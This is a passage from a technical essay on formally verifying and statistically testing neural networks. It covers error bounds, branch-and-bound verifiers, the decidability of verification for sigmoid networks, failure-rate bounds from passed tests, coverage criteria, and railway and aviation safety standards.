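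Raising the threshold lets NNTBFV remove sigmoid neurons, but these neurons still contribute to the output. With a threshold of 0.05, for example, a neuron with a pre-activation of −3 counts as inactive because sigmoid(−3) is about 0.047. If its outgoing weight is 5, it still adds about 0.24 to the next neuron's sum.

Now suppose the method deletes a set D of neurons in one layer, and the output of each has an absolute value of at most τ for every input in the cell. A neuron j in the next layer loses the terms wⱼₖvₖ for all k in D, so its pre-activation changes by at most

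τ · Σ |wⱼₖ| (over deleted neurons k).

Twenty deleted neurons with weights of size 0.5 and τ = 0.05 can therefore shift the sum by 0.5.

In a deeper network, errors from earlier layers add to this. Let eᵢ be the largest error in the output of any remaining neuron in layer i. Let A be the largest sum of absolute weights into any neuron of the next layer, and d the largest such sum over connections from deleted neurons only. Finally, let K be the steepest slope of the activation function, which is ¼ for sigmoid, 1 for tanh and about 1.13 for GELU. Then

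eᵢ₊₁ ≤ K(A·eᵢ + τ·d).

Each layer multiplies the existing error by up to KA and adds its own. If KA is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with depth; if it is below 1, the effect of earlier errors shrinks with each layer. For a sigmoid network with A = 20, KA is 5. A shift of 0.24 in one layer's pre-activations changes that layer's outputs by at most 0.06, the next layer's by at most 0.3 and the following layer's by at most 1.5. The bound of 1.5 is useless because sigmoid outputs can never differ by more than 1. Actual errors are usually smaller than the bounds, because the slope is ¼ only at z = 0 and errors with opposite signs partly cancel.

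Replacing a deleted sigmoid neuron with the constant τ/2, rather than removing it, halves the maximum error. The neuron's output lies between 0 and τ, so the constant is off by at most τ/2. The constant can go into the next layer's biases, so the pruned network is no larger.

However, tests cannot establish that τ holds for a whole cell. A neuron that output 0.047 in every test may output almost 1 on an untested input, which would shift the sum by almost 5 instead of 0.24. If a verifier proves that τ holds for the whole cell, the engineer can use the error bound to calculate the margin that a proof about the pruned network needs.

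### Tests that amount to a proof

Tests can prove a property of a whole cell if the engineer knows how fast the output can change. A number L is a Lipschitz constant for the output N(x) if, for all inputs x and x′,

|N(x) − N(x′)| ≤ L · max |xᵢ − xᵢ′|.

The maximum is over the individual inputs, so moving every input by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.01L. Suppose the postcondition is y ≤ b and a test gives y = b − m. The test passes with margin m, and every point whose inputs all lie within m/L of the test must pass too. If the test is at the centre of a cell and the cell extends no further than m/L in any direction, this single test proves the cell. (For a postcondition that compares two outputs, L has to bound the change in their difference.)

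This reasoning replaces the uniformity hypothesis and has the advantage that L can be calculated from the weights. The product of every layer's largest sum of absolute weights, multiplied by the slope K once for each hidden layer, is a valid L.

The number of tests depends on the margin. The table shows how many are needed for five inputs between 0 and 1, with L = 10 and the same margin everywhere.

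| Margin m | Reach of one test, m/L | Cells per input | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 10⁵ |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 100 | 10¹⁰ |

In general, a network with n inputs needs about (L/2m)ⁿ tests. At a million tests per second, the tests in the first row take a tenth of a second and those in the second row take almost three hours. Smaller cells are necessary only where the margin is small, so refining the grid selectively can save many tests.

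The value of L matters just as much. The method also works for ReLU networks. For the small network introduced earlier, with y = h₁ + h₂, the smallest valid L is 2. At the centre of the square, (0.5, 0.5), the output is 0, so the postcondition y ≤ 1 holds with margin 1. The test therefore proves the property for every point within 1/2 in each direction, which covers the whole square.

Multiplying the weights gives L = 4 instead. With this value, no finite number of tests can prove the property. The output is exactly 1 along the whole edge x₁ = 1, so a test at distance r from the edge has a margin of at most 2r. The test therefore covers a radius of at most r/2, which is too small to cover the edge.

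### Simulation with sensitivity bounds

Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, combined tests and bounds in a similar way, but computed a separate bound for each test. They divide the inputs into cells that extend δ from their centres and process each cell in four steps:

1. Run the network on the centre.
2. For each neuron in the first layer, compute the lowest and highest pre-activation that is possible if every input moves by up to δ.
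3. Apply the activation function to both values and find the larger deviation from the neuron's output in the test.
4. Use the largest deviation in the layer as the δ for the next layer, and continue to the output.

The final deviation, called the maximum sensitivity, bounds how far any output in the cell can be from the tested one. If a test at an admissible centre violates the postcondition, the method reports the network as unsafe. If all the resulting output ranges satisfy the postcondition, it reports the network as safe. Otherwise it reports "uncertain".

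Step 3 assumes that the activation function never decreases, which is true of sigmoid, tanh and ReLU. GELU first falls and then rises, so its lowest output may occur between the two values the method checks.

Xiang and colleagues tried the method on a network with five tanh neurons that predicts the position of the end of a two-jointed robotic arm from its joint angles. The training data covered joint angles from 5π/12 to 7π/12, but the safety property covered the wider range from π/3 to 2π/3. With δ = 0.05, the result was uncertain. They then ran 5,000 random simulations and found no unsafe outputs. With δ = 0.02, the method proved the property.

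A grid with δ = 0.02 needs only 27 cells per joint, or 729 tests in total. Because of the sensitivity bounds, these tests were enough for a proof, even though the random simulation used far more. With five inputs instead of two, an equally fine grid would have 27⁵ cells, about 14 million.

The tests contribute less to this proof than the name "simulation-based" suggests. Step 4 gives every neuron in a layer the same deviation, while interval arithmetic on the same cell keeps a separate range for each neuron, so interval bounds are never looser, and they need no test. The tests do offer a chance to find a counterexample before computing any bounds.

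### Replacing curves with straight pieces

Another approach is to approximate the smooth function with straight segments, so that there is again a finite number of cases. According to Xiang and colleagues, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella did this for sigmoid networks in the early 2010s and passed the approximation to a general-purpose solver. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) dates the first automated verification of neural networks to their 2010 work, but reports that these early methods handled only tens of neurons.

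For a proof about the original network, the approximation needs an error term. Suppose straight lines connect points on the sigmoid curve at intervals of 0.5, from z = −8 to z = 8. The lines are then never more than about 0.003 from the curve. Beyond ±8, the constants 0 and 1 are even closer. A verifier can therefore replace sigmoid(z) with

s(z) + e, where −0.003 ≤ e ≤ 0.003,

and s is the approximation. If the postcondition holds for every permitted value of e at every neuron, it holds for the sigmoid network. Without e, the proof would cover only the approximation. The engineer still has to run any counterexample on the original network, because the chosen values of e may not occur there.

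The linear segments restore something like a path, because a test shows which segment each neuron uses. For all inputs that use the same segments, the output is an affine function of the inputs and the error terms, so one linear program can prove the property for these inputs, as in DeepTBFV. However, there are many more cases to check, because each neuron now has 34 segments instead of two. Halving the width of the segments cuts the error to a quarter but doubles their number.

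The engineer can also choose a piecewise-linear activation function before training, such as hard tanh, which returns its input z when z is between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that range. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) describes exact verification for hard tanh, hard sigmoid and leaky ReLU. Exact verification needs no error term, but the number of cases can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

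### Linear bounds and splitting

Current verifiers usually enclose the curve between two lines instead of following it with many segments. For a pre-activation between 0 and 2, for example, the sigmoid satisfies

0.500 + 0.190z ≤ sigmoid(z) ≤ 0.541 + 0.191z.

The lower line joins the curve's end points, and the upper line lies just above the curve. The verifier substitutes such inequalities backwards through the layers until it has a linear bound on the output in terms of the network's inputs. The minimum or maximum of a linear function over a box is easy to find, and it gives a guaranteed bound on the output.

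If the bound is too loose, the verifier can split the neuron's range, which makes the method another form of branch and bound. Splitting the earlier range at z = 1 reduces the gap between the best pair of parallel lines from 0.041 to 0.007 on the left and 0.012 on the right.

A ReLU is linear on each side of 0, so the verifier needs to split it only once. A sigmoid stays curved however many times it is split, so the verifier may never finish if the property holds with no margin. This is why, as Kaulen and colleagues report, PyRAT's developers call it complete only for ReLU networks, although it also supports sigmoid.

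*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GenBaB, a general version of this method that is now part of α,β-CROWN. GenBaB chooses which neuron to split by estimating how much each split would improve the final bound, reusing linear bounds from its first attempt at a proof. It chooses where to split by searching in advance for the point that leaves the smallest area between the upper and lower lines, and stores the answers in a table. Preparing the table took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network and about 12 minutes for a vision transformer, but the same table can be reused for all properties of a network.

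Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on classifiers for small colour photographs, allowing each pixel to change by 1/255 of its range. They first removed the images for which simple linear bounds gave a proof or an attack found a counterexample. For four-layer networks, the table shows how many of 100 remaining images the verifier proved robust within five minutes each.

| Activation | Neurons per layer | Without splitting | With GenBaB |
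|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 100 | 28 | 58 |
| Sigmoid | 500 | 16 | 24 |
| Tanh | 100 | 25 | 49 |
| Sine | 100 | 4 | 60 |
| GELU | 100 | 44 | 82 |
| GELU | 500 | 27 | 39 |

Splitting helps in every case, but most for sine, which is hard to enclose between two lines because it oscillates. The results worsen quickly as the layers get wider, and even 500 neurons per layer is small by current standards.

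The comparison also revealed a soundness problem in an earlier method. That method had reported proofs of robustness for 96 of 100 images on a sigmoid network that classifies handwritten digits. An attack showed that at most 92 of the 100 could be robust, so at least four of the proofs were wrong.

### Transformers and other mixed networks

Attention, an operation in transformers, multiplies values computed from the input by each other and applies exponentials and divisions. A verifier has to bound all of these operations, some of which have two varying inputs. Shi and colleagues tested four small vision transformers on a total of 300 images for which they had found no counterexample. α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 22 of these images without splitting and for 242 with GenBaB.

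However, these transformers also contain ReLUs, and splitting only the ReLUs, which verifiers already did, was enough to prove 235. Splitting the smooth operations as well added only seven more proofs, so almost all of the improvement came from splitting ReLUs.

The results on a power-grid benchmark were similar. In this benchmark, a network outputs how much electricity each power plant should produce, and the verifier must bound how far that output violates physical constraints involving sines and products. GenBaB proved 22 of the 23 instances, and an attack found a counterexample to the other. α,β-CROWN proved 16 without splitting and 21 with ReLU splits alone.

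Ladner and colleagues report that the vision-transformer benchmark on which α,β-CROWN struggled in 2025 uses two networks that its creators simplified to make verification feasible. The networks have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and they replace the usual layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is linear once training has finished. They classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly, so a proof of robustness for one of them provides little evidence about larger transformers.

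Some networks in the competition's image-generator benchmark also contain a vision transformer. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, a new verifier built with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, each settled 20 of the benchmark's 21 instances. PyRAT settled 19 and NeuralSAT 16. The networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five varying inputs, while the two vision transformers from 2025 have 3,072. These results fit the pattern for ReLU networks, where few inputs often help more than few neurons.

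### Is verification decidable for smooth networks?

A problem is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the correct answer. Verification is decidable for ReLU networks, because a verifier can check the finitely many activation patterns one by one. For sigmoid and tanh networks, no one knows whether such an algorithm exists.

*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connected this question to one that the logician Alfred Tarski raised in the 1950s. Tarski had found an algorithm that determines whether a statement about real numbers is true, as long as the statement uses only addition, multiplication, comparisons and logical terms such as "for every". He asked whether such an algorithm still exists when statements may also contain the exponential function, and the question remains open.

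A positive answer would settle verification for sigmoid networks, because the equation y = sigmoid(z) is equivalent to

(eᶻ + 1)·y = eᶻ.

Replacing every sigmoid in this way turns the verification problem into a statement of the kind Tarski asked about. The same works for tanh.

Isac and colleagues also proved a converse. An algorithm that verified all networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a fourth function, NLReLU(z) = ln(ReLU(z) + 1), would answer Tarski's question positively. The main step is to express the logarithm in terms of these functions. For x between 0 and 1,

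ln x = sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x).

A specification can express the inverses of sigmoid and tanh, which a network does not compute, by requiring sigmoid(a) = x and tanh(b) = x. For x ≥ 1, NLReLU(x − 1) equals ln x. With logarithms, a specification can express multiplication, since pq = r for positive numbers exactly when ln p + ln q = ln r. It can also express the function exp(1/(1 + x²)). Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie had already shown that an algorithm for deciding statements with this function would be enough to answer Tarski's question.

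The converse depends on NLReLU, which few networks use. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, verification might therefore be decidable even if the answer to Tarski's question is no. Isac and colleagues left a proof of the converse without NLReLU to future work. Their theorem does not cover GELU, whose definition uses the normal distribution.

*Verisig* (2018) proves that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions about their parameters, and for deeper networks if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This conjecture in number theory concerns the algebraic relations that can hold between numbers and their exponentials. Macintyre and Wilkie had already shown that it would imply a positive answer to Tarski's question of whether the theory of the real numbers with exponentiation is decidable.

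Later work has not removed the need to assume Schanuel's conjecture. Berarducci and Gallinaro's *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (2026) gives a new proof of Macintyre and Wilkie's result under the same assumption. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (September 2026) still lists decidability with the exponential function as a conjecture.

The open question is about exact real arithmetic. A deployed network accepts only finitely many floating-point inputs, so testing every one would in principle settle whether any given property holds, but would take far too long.

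Allowing a small tolerance also removes the difficulty. Suppose an output of 0 or more counts as a violation, and the engineer accepts a warning whenever the output comes within ε of 0. The engineer covers the inputs with cells that extend ε/L from their centres and tests each centre. If any tested output is at least −ε, the engineer gets a warning. Otherwise, no output anywhere in the cells can reach 0, so the property holds. The number of tests is finite but grows exponentially with the number of inputs. No known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case because, as Isac and colleagues note, the problem is still NP-complete with a tolerance.

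## What can be claimed from tests when nothing is proved?

Many networks are too large or too complicated for a verifier, and the number of tests needed for a proof usually grows exponentially with the number of input variables. An engineer may then have only a list of passed tests. If these tests are a random sample of the inputs the network will receive in use, they support a claim about how often it will fail.

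### A failure rate from passed tests

Let p be the probability that the network fails on a randomly drawn input. If N tests come independently from the same distribution, they all pass with probability

(1 − p)ᴺ.

The 95% bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

If n tests all pass, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n, where 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. A thousand passed tests give a bound of 0.3%. If the true failure rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such test runs would finish without a failure. For 99.9% confidence, the 3 becomes 6.9.

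Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Road traffic in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher.

The two-neuron network for which NNTBFV produced a false proof has a fault that occupies 0.5% of its input square. The table shows what uniformly random tests reveal about it.

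| Tests | Chance that all tests miss the fault | 95% bound if all tests pass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 3.0% |
| 598 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The real failure rate of this network is 0.5%. A hundred passed tests are weak evidence, but the 3% bound they give is true. If the network passed a thousand tests, the bound would be 0.3%, which is below the real rate and therefore false. The network would pass all thousand in only 0.7% of test runs, well within the 5% that the method allows for false bounds.

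The calculation requires tests that are independent of each other and of the network. A thousand frames from one video of the same car provide little more evidence than a single test. If an engineer retrains a network until it passes a fixed set of a thousand tests, the bound no longer applies, because the engineer used those tests to choose the network. The engineer then needs a new sample of tests to get a valid bound.

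### Inputs that an attacker chooses

The bound of 3/N on the failure rate after N passed tests holds for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. If no set of inputs is more than r times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most r times as high, so the bound becomes 3r/N. For example, if some inputs are up to ten times as common on the road as in the test data, a thousand passed tests give a bound of 3% instead of 0.3%.

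No such r exists for an attacker, who chooses inputs rather than drawing them at random. Random inputs make the two-neuron network fail only once in 200 runs, but an attacker who finds a failing input by gradient ascent can make it fail every time. Even a million passed tests would leave room for a failure rate of three in a million, and an attacker needs only one failing input.

Rare violations cause the same difficulty when no attacker is involved, as SobolBox's incorrect answers in the 2025 verification competition show.

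### Cells weighted by use

Engineers often know roughly how frequently different situations occur. A list of situations with their probabilities is called an operational profile. If cell i has probability wᵢ in use and the network fails on a share θᵢ of its inputs, the overall failure rate is

p = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₖθₖ.

Suppose Nᵢ random tests in each cell all pass. The probability of this is at most e raised to the power −(N₁θ₁ + … + Nₖθₖ). It falls below 5% once the sum in brackets exceeds 3, which gives the overall bound

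p ≤ 3 · (largest value of wᵢ/Nᵢ).

If the number of tests in each cell is proportional to its weight, wᵢ/Nᵢ is 1/N in every cell and the bound is again 3/N, so dividing the inputs into cells does not improve it.

The choice matters more for individual cells. Suppose 99% of inputs belong to a common cell and 1% to a rare one, and a thousand tests all pass.

| Tests in common and rare cell | Overall bound | Bound within the rare cell |
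|---|---|---|
| 990 and 10 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 500 and 500 | 0.59% | 0.60% |

The equal split almost doubles the overall bound but bounds the failure rate in the rare cell much more tightly, so it is preferable if failures there are especially dangerous. It also protects somewhat against a wrong profile. If the rare cell actually accounts for 10% of inputs, the overall bound rises to 3% with the first allocation but stays at about 0.54% with the equal split.

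One test per cell supports only a weak claim. Halving each of the five ACAS Xu input ranges gives 32 equal cells. If one random test passes in each, the failure probability for uniformly distributed inputs is at most about 9%, with 95% confidence. With two equally likely functional scenarios and one passed random test in each, the bound is 78%. Testers usually justify so few tests by the uniformity hypothesis, which assumes that if one input in a cell passes, all of them do.

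The tests also have to be random within their cells. The tests that NNTBFV generates by gradient ascent are not random, so they can reveal failures but do not give a failure rate.

### Does dividing the inputs find more faults?

Finding faults is a different goal from estimating a failure rate. For the two-neuron network, splitting each input's range at 0.5 gives four equal cells. The faulty triangle lies entirely in the upper right cell and fills 2% of it. The chance that 100 tests find the fault depends on where they are placed.

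| Tests | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|
| 100 anywhere in the square | 39.4% |
| 25 in each cell | 39.7% |
| 97 in the upper right cell, 1 in each other cell | 86% |
| 97 in the lower left cell, 1 in each other cell | 2% |

Dividing the inputs evenly makes almost no difference. Concentrating the tests helps a lot if the engineer guesses the right cell and hurts a lot if not. A single test would reveal the fault if a cell coincided with the triangle, but drawing that cell requires knowing where the fault is.

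In *Analyzing Partition Testing Strategies* (1991), Elaine Weyuker and Bingchiang Jeng showed that partition testing can be better than random testing, worse or equally good. It is never worse if all cells have the same size and receive the same number of tests. T. Y. Chen and Y. T. Yu later extended this guarantee to cells of different sizes, if the number of tests in each cell is proportional to its size.

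The reason for the guarantee is a standard inequality. With proportional allocation, all tests miss the faults with probability

[(1 − θ₁)^w₁ · (1 − θ₂)^w₂ · … · (1 − θₖ)^wₖ]ᴺ.

The expression in brackets is a weighted geometric mean of the cells' pass rates. For random testing, it is replaced by their weighted arithmetic mean, which is never smaller. The two means are equal when every cell has the same failure rate, and the advantage of partition testing grows as the failure rates differ more.

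In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990), Dick Hamlet and Ross Taylor found partition testing more valuable than random testing only when the cells closely follow the expected faults and a test in those cells is likely to fail. They also found that partition testing, as usually practised, adds little confidence when the tests succeed.

Precondition partition does not meet Hamlet and Taylor's condition, because it makes regular cuts regardless of where the network might fail. Cells based on known difficulties, such as night-time images or aircraft at close range, are more likely to separate high failure rates from low ones.

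### Error rates for an obstacle detector

It is usually unrealistic to expect an image classifier to complete a long test run without failures. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) study a network that detects obstacles in front of driverless freight trains. The dangerous error is missing an obstacle, and they consider an error rate of about 4% realistic.

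With n failures in N tests, the estimated rate is p̂ = n/N. For 99.9% confidence, the engineer adds a margin of

1/(2N) + 3.09 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N).

With p̂ = 0.04, reducing this margin to 0.001 takes 367,702 images. Halving it to 0.0005 would take about four times as many, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of N.

Peleska and colleagues' main objection to this simple count is that nobody can show the images to be independent from the network's point of view. Pictures that look very different to a person may exercise the same neurons. They therefore propose a second method, which divides the images into equivalence classes:

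1. Assign each training and validation image to a class. Two images belong to the same class if a path through the space of images connects them and the network's verdict stays the same all along it.
2. Mark each class as correct or as a particular kind of error, such as a missed obstacle.
3. Draw random images in batches, each large enough to contain at least one image from every known class.
4. Calculate the error rate in each batch, and use the variation between batches to find an upper limit for the true rate.
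5. If an image belongs to an unknown class, increase the batch size and run more tests.

The published example uses invented data because no public collection of real obstacles on railway tracks was available. It assumes ten types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, which gives 55 combinations. Each combination has three groups of missed obstacles and three of false alarms. Adding one group for correctly recognised obstacles and one for correctly recognised empty tracks makes 332 groups to cover.

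Covering all of them takes 52,617 random images on average. In simulations, batches of 90,000 always sufficed. Five batches, or 450,000 images, give an estimated error rate of 2.0% with an upper limit of 2.09% at 99.9% confidence. (The rounded figures in the example give 2.08%.)

The method also estimates how likely it is that the tests have missed a whole class. Peleska and colleagues simulate an extra class and lower its probability until at least one of the five batches misses it. This happens at 10⁻⁵, which they take as the upper limit on the probability of a missed class. The 3/N rule gives a similar limit directly. If none of 450,000 independent images belongs to an unknown class, all unknown classes together have a probability of at most 0.7 × 10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence.

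Testers can use the classes to check whether the sample covers all known kinds of behaviour. The classes don't reduce the number of tests, since the second method needs about 80,000 more images than the first. Nor do they show that the sample resembles what a train will encounter, because if the collection contains no images of fallen trees in snow, no batch will contain them either.

The count also depends on the same kind of uniformity hypothesis as DeepSafe. An image is counted as a missed obstacle if its class is marked as one, which is right only if all images in the class have the same correct answer. An engineer could check this using the label on each test image.

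### Combining several detectors

An error rate of 4% is far too high for a train, so *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) combines several detectors. Each module has two channels, one using a neural network and the other using conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel detects one. Three modules run in parallel, and the train brakes unless all three report a clear track.

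If each channel misses 4% of obstacles and the errors are independent, one module misses 0.04², or 0.16%. All three miss the same obstacle with probability 0.0016³, about 4 × 10⁻⁹. Assuming two obstacles or periods of degraded images per day, the hazard rate is

(2/24) · 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

The limit they adopt for freight trains is 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the design appears to be about 300 times better than necessary.

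Almost all of this margin comes from the assumption of independence. At two obstacles per day, the whole system can miss about one obstacle in 830,000 and stay within the limit. If a shared cause, such as an unusual object the same colour as the track bed, made all six channels miss the same obstacles slightly more often than that, the system would exceed the limit however rare their separate errors were. Testing the combined system to show that it meets the limit would take about 2.5 million independent obstacle images without a miss.

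Gleirscher and colleagues propose to test whether channels are independent by recording which pixels each one relied on and applying a χ² test. This can expose strong dependence, but passing the test does not show that joint errors are as rare as one in 830,000, and two channels may rely on different pixels and still fail on the same image. For fog and snow, which affect all cameras, Gleirscher and colleagues rely on the sensors to detect the poor images and stop the train.

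### Neuron coverage

Software testers also judge a set of tests by how much of the program it runs. Line coverage is useless for neural networks, because a single test that activates one neuron runs every line of the neuron code. In 2017, the testing tool DeepXplore therefore introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates. NNTBFV's figure of 90.67% for the ACAS Xu networks is a measurement of this kind.

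Tests can achieve high neuron coverage and still miss serious faults. In the small network from the beginning, the test (0.8, 0.3) activates both hidden neurons and satisfies y ≤ 0.9. This one test achieves 100% neuron coverage, although 5.25% of the square violates the property. Low coverage is also hard to interpret, because some neurons may be inactive for every admissible input.

### MC/DC for networks

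Aviation standards require a stricter criterion for the most critical software, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the decision

(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4,

four tests are enough:

| a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | true | false | false |
| true | false | true | true |
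| false | false | true | false |
| false | true | true | true |

The second and third tests differ only in the first condition and have different outcomes, so they show its effect. The third and fourth do the same for b = 0, and the first and fourth for c ≠ 4.

Youcheng Sun, Huang and four colleagues adapted this idea to neural networks in 2018. They treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the preceding layer as its conditions. Their criterion closest to MC/DC is called sign-sign coverage. Two tests cover a pair of neurons under this criterion if the earlier neuron switches between active and inactive, no other neuron in its layer switches, and the later neuron switches too. Three other criteria replace one or both switches with a large change in value.

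The 300 hidden neurons of an ACAS Xu network form 12,500 pairs in adjacent layers, so sign-sign coverage is much more demanding than neuron coverage. It is still feasible, unlike covering all of the estimated twenty billion linear regions.

The method covers a pair by starting from a known input and using a linear program to find the nearest input with the required switches. For large networks, it uses a gradient search instead. Sun, Huang and colleagues tried the criteria on ten classifiers of handwritten digits, each at least 97% accurate. They counted two tests as a fault if their images were close together but received different labels.

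| Criterion | Coverage achieved | Share of test pairs with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | 86.7% to 100% | 5.8% to 18.9% |
| Value-sign | 99.1% to 100% | 5.0% to 15.8% |
| Sign-value | 98.3% to 100% | 2.4% to 6.7% |
| Value-value | 93.9% to 100% | 4.5% to 21.1% |

The tests find faults, but a network's coverage is a poor guide to how many faults it has. Nine of the ten networks reached 100% value-sign coverage, while their share of faulty pairs ranged from 5.0% to 15.8%. These shares are also not failure rates in use, because the method constructs its tests instead of sampling them.

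The experiment also does not show that the coverage criteria make the tests effective. The linear program searches for inputs very close to a known image, where attacks also find faults. A fair comparison would use the same number of nearby images, generated without aiming for coverage.

Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues examined the link more directly for neuron coverage in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They modified existing attacks to generate tests that activated more neurons. Higher coverage led to fewer detected faults, less natural images and a stronger bias towards particular labels. This is good evidence against using neuron coverage as a target, though it doesn't settle whether the MC/DC variants are useful.

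Knowing which neurons are uncovered can still help an engineer decide where to look for another test, but a coverage percentage does not bound the failure rate.

### What safety standards accept

For conventional aircraft software, both tests and proofs can count towards certification. The standard DO-178C and its supplement DO-333 allow formal methods but require them to be sound. Urban and Miné describe how engineers can replace part of unit testing by using the tool Frama-C to prove individual C functions correct. Solvers automatically prove 95% of the conditions needed for these proofs, and people help with the rest.

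A proof about source code applies to the compiled program only if the compilation is also certified. Neural networks raise a similar question, because a verifier usually analyses a file of weights and not the code that runs on the aircraft.

These rules were designed for hand-written software. The MC/DC requirement applies to code, so a network's code can satisfy it without anyone learning much about the trained weights. *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023), a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and Collins Aerospace, examines how formal methods could support the approval of learned components.

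Railway standards have the same gap. According to Gleirscher and colleagues, EN 50128 and EN 50129 do not consider functions whose behaviour depends on training data. EN 50129 also accepts redundancy as an argument only against random hardware faults, so it does not cover multiplying the error rates of imperfectly trained networks. Gleirscher and colleagues turn to ANSI/UL 4600, a general standard for autonomous systems, which allows a safety case to include remaining errors from machine learning. The standard sets no numerical limits for these errors, so the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour comes from separate studies of railway risk.

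On this basis, Peleska and colleagues consider driverless freight and metro trains certifiable on open tracks, but not high-speed passenger trains. They found no reliable failure rates for camera-based obstacle detection above 120 kilometres per hour. Their assessment is a thought experiment, and at the end of 2023 they knew of no open-track prototype that was fully certified to run without staff.
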